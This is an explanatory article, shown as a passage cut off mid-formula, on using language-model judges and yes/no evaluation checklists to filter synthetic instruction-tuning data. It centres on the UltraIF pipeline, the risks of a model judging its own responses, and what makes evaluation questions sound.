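# Filtering synthetic instruction-tuning responses with evaluation questions, and the risk of a model judging its own work

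## Why do synthetic instruction datasets need a filter?

Synthetic instruction datasets contain model-written examples for training language models. Each example pairs an instruction, such as a request for a poem or a summary, with a response. Developers generate hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and many of the responses fail to do what the instruction asks. A filter checks for those failures and discards them before training. One common kind of filter uses a language model, often the same one that wrote the responses, to check each response one requirement at a time.

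### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

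Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one, continues training in next-word prediction on pairs of instructions and responses. Developers mask the instruction, so the model learns to predict only the response, including any mistakes in it. If an instruction asks for ten books and the response lists nine, training makes the model more likely to list nine books when asked for ten.

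Many developers then train on preference pairs, each made up of an accepted and a rejected response to the same instruction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains on these pairs without the reinforcement learning that earlier methods relied on. DPO compares the probability the model gives each response with the probability a frozen copy of the model gives it. It then adjusts the model to raise the accepted response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Because only the relative change matters, both probabilities can fall, and Lambert notes that they often do, with the rejected response's falling further.

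### Why models write the data

People wrote the early instruction data, which is slow and expensive work. Lambert judges that models now write better responses to instructions at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets have grown accordingly. Stanford's Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, had 52,000 examples. The data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2, has more than a million.

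One objection to synthetic data is that it can cause model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output narrows what the model can produce and amplifies small mistakes. Lambert reads the evidence as showing that collapse mostly comes from training on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model. Strong quality filters, varied source models and some human data largely prevent it. A developer who relies on one model for everything therefore depends on the filter more than most.

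Developers also want the instructions to be hard, because real requests often carry several constraints at once. A constraint is one requirement, such as a length, a tone or a topic. "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books" has three: the tone, the number and the kind of book. That example comes from *ULTRAIF*, in which An, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for writing and checking such instructions. They warn that earlier methods made responses less correct by overemphasizing complexity.

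### How small failure rates add up

The main reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model meets any single constraint 90% of the time, and a miss on one constraint says nothing about a miss on another. Its chance of meeting all four constraints in an instruction is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

So only 66% of the responses meet all four, and about a third of an unfiltered dataset would train the model to make at least one mistake.

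The 90% figure is realistic. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with an average of 6.8 natural-language requirements, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but only 53.0% to 76.5% of final responses, depending on the model, met every one. If each requirement were met independently 90.6% of the time, a response with 6.8 requirements would meet them all 51% of the time, a little below the measured range. Differences in the number of requirements per task would raise the real figure, as would failures concentrated in the harder tasks. Average pass rates fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20.

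These tasks were also easier than those in raw synthetic data, because Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model satisfied all of its requirements at least once in eight attempts. A pipeline that adds constraints automatically, without such a check, will sometimes produce instructions that contradict themselves or that its model cannot follow.

The assumption of independence is also fairly accurate. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 simultaneous constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average, and met all eight 5.7% of the time. If each constraint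 had an independent 41% chance of being met, the models would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. But the averages combine models of very different ability, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes.

Adding constraints can also make each one harder to meet, though how much harder depends on the model. Xu and colleagues found that models met roughly the same share of individual constraints as tasks grew. In Vasileva's tests, that share fell with each added constraint, by about 2% of its previous value for Claude 4.7 Opus and by 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark built on long documents, reports that constraints elsewhere in a document barely affect frontier models, while smaller models degrade steadily. Small models are tempting for data generation because they are cheap to run in bulk, so the simple calculation may overestimate the quality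 of the data that some pipelines produce.

Lambert points out that later stages of training can repair some noise in the instruction data, so a filter doesn't need to catch every bad example. But Lambert probably had less noise in mind than a third of the responses, and a later stage can do little to repair it if its data comes from the same unfiltered source.

### Generate several responses, keep the ones that pass

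Even if a model fails a third of the time, rejection sampling can draw training data from its successful responses. The generator, the model that writes the responses, produces several for each instruction, and a check selects some of them for training. In the version Lambert describes, a trained scoring model ranks the responses, often 10 to 30 or more per instruction, and only the best are used for fine-tuning. A filter for constraints can use a simpler rule and keep every response that meets all the constraints.

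If a generator succeeds 66% of the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts yield at least one fully correct response about 99% of the time. But attempts often aren't independent, since a generator that misreads an instruction may misread it every time. And if a generator almost never succeeds, the filter has few correct responses to select. Vasileva found that taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more constraints before their performance collapsed.

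This requires a way to tell correct responses from faulty ones. A short program can check a word count or a required phrase, but no program can reliably decide whether a text has Shakespeare's tone. Human checkers are expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent.

Developers therefore use a language model, called a judge, to assess responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines this practice as using a capable model to evaluate the outputs of "other (or the same)" models. The developer can ask the judge the question in three ways, shown here for the request for ten Chinese books.

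| Format | Question to the judge | Possible answer | Use in a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | How good is this response, from 1 to 10? | 7 | Keep everything above a cutoff, without knowing what cost the response three points |
| Comparison | Which of these two responses is better? | The first | Pick a winner, even if both list only nine books |
| One question per constraint | Does it list exactly ten books? Are they all Chinese? Is it written in Shakespeare's tone? | Yes, yes, no | Reject the response and record which constraint it broke |

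*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the third format as a question of "whether" instead of "how much". Each yes/no question is an evaluation question, and the full set for one instruction is its checklist. The format suits detailed requests, such as one that *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits into eight questions about a set of ten hotel reviews. It also suits filtering, because the developer needs to know whether a response is fit to train on. A comparison can't determine that, and an overall score can only do so if someone chooses a cutoff.

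### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can wrongly mark a response as meeting a constraint (a false acceptance) or as failing it (a false rejection).

A false acceptance puts a faulty response into the training data, labelled as correct. Supervised fine-tuning does not detect the error, so if a request for ten books is paired with an answer listing nine, the model learns to produce more answers like it. A false rejection removes a good response, but the developer can usually generate another, so the loss is mostly computing time and data.

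A filter can do damage by rejecting good responses. If the judge keeps rejecting one kind of good response, such as dry humour, that kind disappears from the dataset. The damage is more direct in a preference pair, because training steers the model away from the wrongly rejected response.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If responses meet 90% of their constraints, a judge that answers yes to every question is right 90% of the time, but its false-acceptance rate, the share of unmet constraints it marks as met, is 100%. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of checklist judges, reports its main results as the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail, rather than as accuracy. An output passes only if every answer is yes.

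It also matters whether the errors repeat. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and synthetic preference data as biased but not very noisy. Scattered errors partly cancel out over a large dataset. But a judge that accepts one kind of failure will probably accept it every time, which consistently trains the model toward that failure.

### When the generator is also the judge

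Self-judging means using the same model to generate responses and to judge them. An and colleagues did this in one version of their pipeline, using LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

A developer who uses the same model to write responses and answer the evaluation questions doesn't have to host or pay for a second model. Sometimes no stronger model is available, because a laboratory already has the best one or a small team lacks the hardware to run anything larger. Some commercial licences also restrict the use of a model's outputs to build competing models, and a developer may want to avoid the risk that this covers yes/no verdicts used to select training data.

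Self-judging raises two worries beyond the mistakes that any judge makes, whoever wrote the text, such as miscounting the words in a long answer.

A judge shows self-preference when it is unjustifiably more lenient towards its own output than towards other models' output. It might flag an unfunny joke in another model's response but pass an equally unfunny one in its own, because the phrasing is the kind it would choose. Lambert reports that several studies have found that models prefer their own responses to those of other models. That finding alone does not establish unfairness, since a model's own response may be better. Self-preference is a problem for a filter when the judge passes its own failures more readily than comparable failures by other models.

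In a shared misunderstanding, the judge misses an error because it holds the same mistaken idea that produced it. Suppose a model takes "Shakespeare's tone" to mean modern sentences with "thou" and "forsooth" scattered through them. It will write that as the generator and accept it as the judge. It would accept the same text from any other model, so the failure is not a bias towards its own work. Vasileva also argues that judge models struggle to detect broken constraints in instructions with many constraints, where models fail most often, which is why that benchmark uses programs for every check.

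Self-preference and shared misunderstanding require different tests. A researcher can look for self-preference by comparing how often a judge passes faulty responses of its own with how often it passes faulty responses from other models. A shared misunderstanding can leave those two rates equal, because the judge passes the faulty Shakespeare whichever model wrote it. To find it, the researcher needs a second judge that does not share the mistake, such as a human reader.

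## How does a checklist filter decide what to keep, and does it help?

UltraIF is the pipeline behind the request for ten Chinese books in Shakespeare's tone. An and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. They first train a model, UltraComposer, to add a constraint to an instruction and write the matching evaluation question. They then use UltraComposer to produce hard instructions, generate responses to them and keep the responses that pass the evaluation questions.

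### Turning user prompts into evaluation questions

To train the composer on real requests, An and colleagues started with ShareGPT, a collection of more than 52,000 chat histories that users had shared. They gave the users' instructions to LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They prompted the model to find each constraint and rewrite the instruction without it. The prompt lists five types of constraint: content, number, style, format and language. If an instruction has no constraints, the model only reports that.

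A second prompt asks for an evaluation question for each constraint. The question must cover that constraint and no other. For the Shakespeare request, the two steps produce something like this:

| Constraint | Instruction without it | Evaluation question |
|---|---|---|
| In Shakespeare's tone | Recommend me ten Chinese books. | Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone? |
| Ten books | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me some Chinese books. | Does the response recommend exactly ten books? |
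| Chinese books | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten books. | Are all the recommended books Chinese? |

The first row comes from An and colleagues. They also identify the other two constraints, but the wording in those rows is only illustrative.

This work produced about 200,000 training examples. An and colleagues used them to fine-tune a smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reverse the decomposition. The model receives the simplified instruction and learns to output the original one and its evaluation question. From the first row, it learns to turn "Recommend me ten Chinese books" into the Shakespeare version and to add the question about tone.

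The resulting UltraComposer can add realistic constraints to instructions it has never seen. For "What is the meaning of life?", it added a requirement to explain the answer in five paragraphs. For a request for the opening scene of a horror film, it required the style of a gothic horror author and produced an evaluation question about whether the response evokes a dark, eerie and ominous atmosphere.

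### Adding constraints over several rounds

The composer adds constraints in rounds. Its output from one round becomes its input for the next, and each new evaluation question joins the earlier ones. The Shakespeare request could grow like this:

| Round | Instruction | Question added to the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Recommend me some books. | None |
| 1 | Recommend me some Chinese books. | Are all the recommended books Chinese? |
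| 2 | Recommend me ten Chinese books. | Does the response recommend exactly ten books? |
| 3 | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books. | Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone? |

As An and colleagues describe it, the checklist covers only the constraints that the composer added. If the starting instruction had been "Recommend me ten books", no question would cover the number, and a response with nine books could pass. Real users often include their own constraints, so this gap probably affects many examples.

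Unlike some other pipelines, UltraIF also doesn't check that a new constraint fits the instruction. An and colleagues argue that the composer doesn't need this check because it learned from real requests. If the composer produces a contradiction, such as a request for a one-word answer in five paragraphs, only the response filter can catch it.

### Generating and judging the responses

A model then generates several responses to the finished instruction. An and colleagues call the number K and do not give its value. An accepted response to the Shakespeare request might read:

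> Gentle friend, if thou wouldst sail to far Cathay by candlelight, take these ten for thy fleet: *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where love doth wither ere it bloom; *Journey to the West*, *Water Margin* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, for long winter nights; *The Scholars*, to mock vain learning; *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*, for ghosts; *The Analects*, *Mencius* and the *Tao Te Ching*, for counsel; and last, Lu Xun's *Call to Arms*, that stings like truth.

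A rejected response might begin "Here are ten great Chinese books to start with" and list the same titles, each with a plain modern description.

The judge receives the instruction, one response and the checklist. For each question it writes a short explanation and then "YES" or "NO". The first response gets three yeses. The second gets yeses for the number and the kind of book, and a no for the tone.

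An and colleagues do not state the acceptance rule in their paper. A response might need a yes on every question, or only on a certain share of them. If each of three questions has an independent 90% chance of a yes, 73% of responses pass when all three must be yes, and 97% pass when one may be no. Under the looser rule, the plain list of books would enter the training data as a correct answer to a request for Shakespeare's tone.

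Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, count UltraIF among the methods that have a model judge the whole instruction and response together, and argue that such methods often fail to verify every constraint. That description is only partly right, because UltraIF's judge gives a separate verdict on each constraint. But it gives all the verdicts in a single call, so with a long checklist it might still check each constraint less carefully than if it were given one question at a time.

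The accepted responses become data for supervised fine-tuning. The two book lists would also make a good preference pair, because they differ in little except tone. An and colleagues ran three rounds of preference training, with harder instructions each time. In the third round, DPO made both the accepted and the rejected responses less likely, and scores on some benchmarks fell. The scores recovered when the researchers replaced DPO in that round with a method that also rewards giving the accepted response a high probability.

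### Which model did what

An and colleagues tested two versions of the pipeline. They call them "strong-to-weak" and "self-alignment".

| Step | Strong-to-weak | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Find constraints in user prompts and write the example questions | LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| Add constraints and write questions for new instructions | UltraComposer (fine-tuned from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct) | UltraComposer (fine-tuned from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
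| Generate responses | LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Judge responses | LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Learn from the accepted responses | LLaMA-3.1-8B base model | LLaMA-3.1-8B base model |

The name "self-alignment" is misleading in two ways. First, the small model judges its own responses against a checklist that the 70B model helped to shape, by teaching the composer what constraints to add and what questions to ask. Second, the base model learns from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

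Both versions are self-judging, so comparing them can't show whether an independent judge would do better.

### What the pass rates measure

An and colleagues report that 85% of UltraIF's output passed when they built the fine-tuning data, and 60% when they built the preference data. The figures for AutoIF, an earlier method that checks responses with code, were 20% and 26%. The researchers present this difference as a gain in efficiency and estimate that UltraIF costs three to five times less for the same amount of data. Based on the pass rates alone, it would cost about 4.3 times less for fine-tuning data and 2.3 times less for preference data.

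But a high pass rate can come from good responses or from a lenient judge. The share of responses that pass is

(share correct × share of correct responses that pass) + (share faulty × share of faulty responses that pass).

If every response is judged accurately, a pass rate of 85% means that 85% of the responses are correct. But suppose that only 66% are correct, as with four constraints that a model meets 90% of the time each. A judge that passes every correct response and 56% of the faulty ones also produces a pass rate of 85%:

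(0.66 × 1) + (0.34 × 0.56) ≈ 0.85.

In that case, 22% of the accepted responses would be faulty. That would still be an improvement on the 34% that were faulty before filtering, but the remaining errors would not be detectable from the pass rate.

InFoBench, the benchmark from Qin and colleagues that splits instructions into yes/no questions, offers a rough comparison. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct met 81% of the individual requirements on it. If the model met each of UltraIF's constraints at the same rate, independently of the others, 81% of its responses would satisfy a one-question checklist, but only 54% would satisfy a three-question one. The 85% pass rate is therefore unsurprising if most checklists had one question. If most had three, it would suggest easier constraints, a loose acceptance rule or a lenient judge. An and colleagues do not report how many questions the checklists had, or which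 of the two judges produced the pass rates.

The rate for preference data may be lower because the instructions had more constraints, or because an instruction counted as a pass only if it yielded both an accepted and a rejected response. AutoIF's rates are hard to compare with UltraIF's because AutoIF uses different instructions and filters the instructions as well as the responses. Code also checks constraints such as an exact word count more strictly than a language model does.

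Some leniency from a judge model would be unsurprising. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judge models, even Gemini 3 Pro was worse at identifying broken constraints than met ones, though part of that gap is because broken constraints were less common.

People could settle the question directly by checking a sample of the verdicts. An and colleagues report no such check, even though they prompted for questions that "human evaluators can use". They have released both datasets, so another team could still do it.

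### What the filter adds to the trained model

The best evidence that the filter works comes from An and colleagues, who fine-tuned models with and without filtering out low-quality responses. Scores were 3.35 to 5.36 points lower without the filter, and the gap widened as the instructions gained constraints. This fits the idea that each added constraint gives a response another chance to fail, so the filter has more faulty responses to remove. The filter also mattered more than the difficulty of the instructions. Adding constraints over three rounds improved scores by only 0.73 to 1.66 points, even with the filter.

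The result shows that the judge's verdicts carry useful information. If the judge had accepted everything, removing it would have changed nothing, and if it had rejected responses at random, it would only have made the dataset smaller. But the experiment can't show how accurate the verdicts were, because even the lenient judge in the example above would have cut the share of faulty data by a third.

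It also does not separate two ways a filter can help. A filter can choose the better responses to an instruction, and it can remove bad instructions, since no response can pass if the instruction contradicts itself. A developer could get the second benefit with less computation by checking the instructions before generating any responses.

An and colleagues also ran a comparison that covers the whole pipeline, including the composer. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 ShareGPT examples and, separately, on 10,000 UltraIF examples from the strong-to-weak version.

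| Benchmark | How it scores responses | ShareGPT | UltraIF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (all constraints met) | Code | 43.99 | 53.97 | +9.98 |
| Multi-IF (first turn) | Code | 44.69 | 52.55 | +7.86 |
| LiveBench (instruction following) | Automatically, against objective answers | 33.20 | 42.20 | +9.00 |
| InFoBench | GPT-4 | 81.56 | 81.91 | +0.35 |
| FollowBench | GPT-4 | 59.59 | 59.50 | −0.09 |

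IFEval has about 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check. Multi-IF extends it to three-turn conversations in several languages. Because programs score both benchmarks, the gains can't come from a model scoring the final test too generously. The filter may have let faulty responses into the training data, but the trained model still follows checkable constraints better.

UltraIF's clearest gains are on constraints that a program could have checked. Its main advantage over code-based filters is that it can also handle constraints such as tone, content and style. InFoBench and FollowBench, the last two rows, test many of these, but UltraIF's fine-tuning data did no better on them than the ShareGPT examples. This may be partly because there was little room to improve on InFoBench, where the ShareGPT model already matched LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Preference training then raised UltraIF's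 score by 1.65 points on InFoBench and 0.49 on FollowBench.

UltraIF's lead over earlier methods is uneven too. With similar amounts of fine-tuning data, it beat AutoIF by 6.84 points on IFEval and 1.29 on InFoBench. But AutoIF led by 0.91 points on FollowBench, and two other methods, Evol-Instruct and Conifer, did better on LiveBench until UltraIF added preference training. The method in *IFDECORATOR* (2025) outperformed UltraIF's 8B model on most benchmarks.

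### Catching up with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct

For their main result, An and colleagues ran the self-alignment version at a larger scale. They fine-tuned the base model on about 175,000 examples, then trained it on 20,000 preference pairs. They describe the resulting model as matching LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct at following instructions.

| Benchmark | UltraIF, scaled up | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Difference |
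|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (all constraints met) | 71.35 | 69.13 | +2.22 |
| IFEval (individual constraints) | 79.38 | 77.46 | +1.92 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 69.63 | 68.54 | +1.09 |
| Multi-IF, second turn | 58.28 | 59.63 | −1.35 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 46.86 | 51.26 | −4.40 |
| LiveBench (instruction following) | 56.00 | 57.10 | −1.10 |
| InFoBench | 80.70 | 81.33 | −0.63 |
| FollowBench | 62.55 | 63.41 | −0.86 |

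The new model scores higher than LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on IFEval and the first turn of Multi-IF, and lower everywhere else. Most of the differences are too small to mean much. With about 500 prompts, chance can easily move an IFEval score by two points. The exception is the 4.4-point gap on the third turn of Multi-IF, which is very unlikely to be chance over 4,501 conversations. The new model has more trouble when constraints build up over a conversation.

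"Matching" is therefore a fair description for single requests, but only of how well the model follows instructions. The new model scored 68.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.8%. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 55.5% against 65.2%. The new model did much better on Arena Hard, where GPT-4 compares answers to difficult user questions, with a win rate of 31.4% against 18.3%.

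The filter accounts for only part of the catching up. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 10,000 to 175,000 examples raised the IFEval score from 55.82 to 69.87, a gain more than twice as large as the biggest loss An and colleagues saw when they removed the filter.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also suggests that the amount of data matters. In its experiments, choosing a smaller, higher-quality subset helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset worked better on IFEval. This is compatible with UltraIF's results, because general quality is different from meeting the constraints in an instruction. But it suggests that a strict filter could lose some of its benefit if the developer doesn't generate enough new responses to replace the rejected ones.

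The larger run also changed the kind of data, as well as the amount. An and colleagues added 150,000 instructions from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection, and 10,000 from No Robots, which skilled human annotators wrote. They also added multi-turn conversations. They report that these conversations alone improved InFoBench by 1.18 points and LiveBench by 5.10, but the scores they give differ by 2.08 and 7.60. The scores with the added conversations are also identical to those for preference training in their main results. At least one of these figures must be a mistake, so it is unclear how much the conversations contributed.

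### Is a smaller model a better judge?

An and colleagues conclude that a smaller supervisor gives better results than a larger one. By "supervisor" they mean the model that both generates and judges the responses. With 10,000 fine-tuning examples each, the two versions scored as follows:

| Benchmark | 70B model generates and judges | 8B model generates and judges |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (all constraints met) | 53.97 | 55.82 |
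| Multi-IF, third turn | 22.29 | 28.07 |
| LiveBench (instruction following) | 42.20 | 46.60 |
| InFoBench | 81.91 | 77.78 |
| FollowBench | 59.50 | 55.88 |

The 8B supervisor did better on the three benchmarks with automatic scoring, and the 70B supervisor did better on the two that GPT-4 scores. After preference training, the 70B version was also slightly ahead on IFEval, and the order on the other benchmarks did not change.

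The generator and the judge changed together, so either could have caused the differences. The results therefore aren't evidence that a small model is a good judge of its own work. The 8B model's responses may be easier for an 8B base model to imitate, which would help even if the 8B judge's verdicts were worse.

The losses on InFoBench and FollowBench fit a more worrying explanation. A small judge may be adequate for checking constraints such as format and length but miss failures of tone or content, which GPT-4 is more likely to detect than a program is. But the 70B model probably also writes better responses, which would produce the same pattern.

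Changing one role at a time would separate these explanations. If the 8B model generated all the responses, and the 8B and 70B models each filtered the same set, any difference in the trained models would come from the judging. An and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Training a model on its own accepted responses

In another experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses, judged them and then trained on the ones it accepted. Its scores rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points on IFEval, 3.74 to 5.38 on Multi-IF, 2.5 on LiveBench and 2.29 on FollowBench. The first three benchmarks score responses automatically, so their gains are good evidence that a model can improve by filtering its own responses, at least on constraints a program can check.

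An and colleagues say that this worked "even without a more powerful supervisor". That is true of the responses and verdicts, but the instructions and evaluation questions came from the composer, which was trained on the 70B model's examples. It is unclear whether the 8B model could have improved with a checklist it wrote entirely by itself.

UltraIF made a model worse in an outside test by Li and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method. When they used UltraIF to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model of similar size, the model's average score across four benchmarks fell from 52.8 to 49.5. Its score for meeting every constraint fell from 71.2 to 67.1 on IFEval and from 50.9 to 45.1 on FollowBench.

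The filter may not have caused the fall. Li and colleagues trained with an online form of DPO, in which the model produces new responses during training. SPAR, another earlier method they tested this way, lowered Qwen's average by almost as much, to 49.9. Their IFEval test also had only 108 prompts, so a four-point drop there could be due to chance. But An and colleagues trained only Llama models, so their gains may not carry over to other model families.

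## What makes a good evaluation question?

A judge can only answer the questions on the checklist. If a constraint has no question, or its question is vague, a faulty response can pass even when the judge makes no mistake. In UltraIF, the composer writes the questions, so any flaw in them carries over into the filter.

### Four properties

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) want a checklist on which a response is acceptable if, and only if, every answer is yes. To come close to that, the checklist must be comprehensive, covering most of what matters, and the instruction must entail each question. The researchers also want each question to be atomic, asking about one thing, and objective, leaving little room for opinion. They want easy questions because false acceptances often do more harm than false rejections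 in reinforcement learning.

| Property | Instruction | Flawed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Maintain a neutral but informative tone. | Is the tone neutral but informative? | Is the tone neutral? Is the response informative? |
| Objective | Recommend me ten Chinese books. | Does the response recommend enough books? | Does the response recommend exactly ten books? |
| Comprehensive | As a journalist covering border news, say whether the US border is open to Canada. | Does the response say whether the border is open? (the only question) | Add: Does the response adopt the perspective of a journalist covering border news? |
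| Entailed by the instruction | What color goes best with teal? | Does the response explain why the color goes well with teal? | Does the response identify a color that pairs well with teal? |

The tone, journalist and teal examples are adapted from *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models follow instructions in six languages.

These flaws cause different errors. Without the journalist question, even a perfect judge would accept an answer in the wrong voice. The flawed teal question would make the judge reject "coral", a complete answer to what the user asked. With "enough books", the judge has to choose the number. With a compound question, it has to decide how to grade a response that is neutral but uninformative.

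The properties can also conflict. For the instruction "Create a short, concise summary", the XIFBench guidelines recommend asking separately whether the summary is short and whether it is concise. Both questions are atomic, but two careful readers could disagree about the answers. "Is the summary under 100 words?" would be objective, but the user never set that limit. A pipeline that writes its own instructions can avoid the conflict by including the limit in the instruction.

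Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Soft-SVeRL* that subjective tasks may not divide into separate pass-or-fail questions. For example, a poem can meet every stated constraint and still be bad.

### How often are generated questions sound?

For XIFBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o split each instruction into evaluation questions. Two annotators checked the questions for a sample of 60 instructions. They found that 99.8% of the questions were about something the instruction explicitly stated and that 95.9% were atomic. The questions covered every stated constraint for 93.3% of the instructions.

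GPT-4o therefore almost never invented a constraint, but it missed at least one in about 4 of the 60 instructions. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of incomplete checklists could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. A checklist is also more likely to contain a flaw than any single question is. If each question has an independent 95.9% chance of being atomic, about 19% of five-question checklists contain at least one compound question.

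Many pipelines would probably do worse, because real users' requests are messier. Li, Chen and colleagues removed unclear instructions by hand and built most of the others by combining constraints that GPT-4o had written separately, which should make the constraints easier to separate again. The audit also did not test whether questions were objective, so "Is the summary short?" would have counted as sound.

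### Writing questions after seeing flawed responses

The simplest way to produce a checklist is to show a model the instruction and ask it for questions. Viswanathan and colleagues call this the direct method, and they worry that the questions tend to restate pieces of the instruction without covering how a response might go wrong.

Their alternative, the candidate-based method, starts by having four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to the instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from Alibaba, then uses these responses, which vary in quality, to write a checklist of the possible ways to fail. Suppose one response to the request for ten Chinese books includes a British travel book about China. The larger model might then include a question about whether each book is by a Chinese author, which it might not have written from the instruction alone.

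The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist on instructions from InFoBench. They rated the checklists for 50 instructions by hand and used GPT-4o to rate the checklists for all 500.

| Property | Direct, rated by hand | Candidate-based, rated by hand | Direct, rated by GPT-4o | Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
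| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Entailed by the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |

The hand ratings and GPT-4o's ratings both favour the candidate-based checklists overall. The hand ratings gave them 28 wins against 19, which could be chance, but GPT-4o's preference across 500 instructions is less likely to be. The candidate-based questions were slightly less likely to follow from the instruction, perhaps because a flawed response can suggest complaints that the user never raised.

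GPT-4o's ratings and the researchers' ratings differ on whether seeing responses makes a checklist more comprehensive. They also differ widely on atomicity, for which GPT-4o gave the direct checklists 98.6 and the researchers gave them 68.0. The different sets of instructions may explain part of that gap, but GPT-4o probably overlooked many compound questions. A developer who relies on a model to check the questions could miss them too.

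To see whether the better ratings led to better models, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Direct | Candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (all constraints met) | 72.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

The candidate-based checklists did better on IFEval and FollowBench but made no difference on InFoBench. The researchers warn that their models' IFEval scores varied moderately from run to run, so the three-point gap there is weak evidence.

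A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage of candidate-based checklists. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), which presents a software library of ten published checklist methods, tested both approaches on 100 pairs of responses in which the better response was known. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. The better response scored higher in 75 pairs with direct checklists and in 70 with candidate-based ones. That difference is too small to show that the direct method is better, but the result suggests that a strong enough model may not need to see flawed responses first.

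Zhou and Tan also include tools for repairing model-written checklists. One merges questions with the same meaning, and another tests whether a language model can apply each question. Improving a checklist with these tools may take less compute than improving it by generating several responses to every instruction.

### From scores to preference pairs

Viswanathan and colleagues used the candidate-based method to build WildChecklists, a dataset of 130,000 instructions with checklists. The instructions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses, and the researchers used its checklist to decide which was better.

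The questions are yes-or-no, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response from 0 to 100 on each one. Its instructions are to ignore anything the question doesn't cover. In the prompt's example, the user wants a factual and funny sentence about a vegan meat substitute. On factual detail, a sentence full of facts but without a joke scores 100, and a funny sentence without facts scores 0.

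The judge scores each question 25 times, and the researchers average the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging makes the random error five times smaller. It does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Averaging also takes a lot of computing time. Collecting 25 scores per question took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, compared with 40 hours for five scores. Five were enough for InFoBench and IFEval, but with fewer than 25 the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation. Repeated scoring therefore seems most useful for the ambiguous constraints that a program can't check.

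For some questions, a model also writes a short program to check the response, if it is certain that the program can answer the question exactly. A program can detect whether a text contains Arabic letters, for example, but not whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams, because a plan can describe them in many ways. The program gives a score of 0 or 100, which the researchers average with the judge's score. A response that fails an exact check can still get 50 on that question if the judge wrongly gives it 100.

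The model that writes the checklist also gives each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. The response's overall score is

(weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …) ÷ (weight₁ + weight₂ + …).

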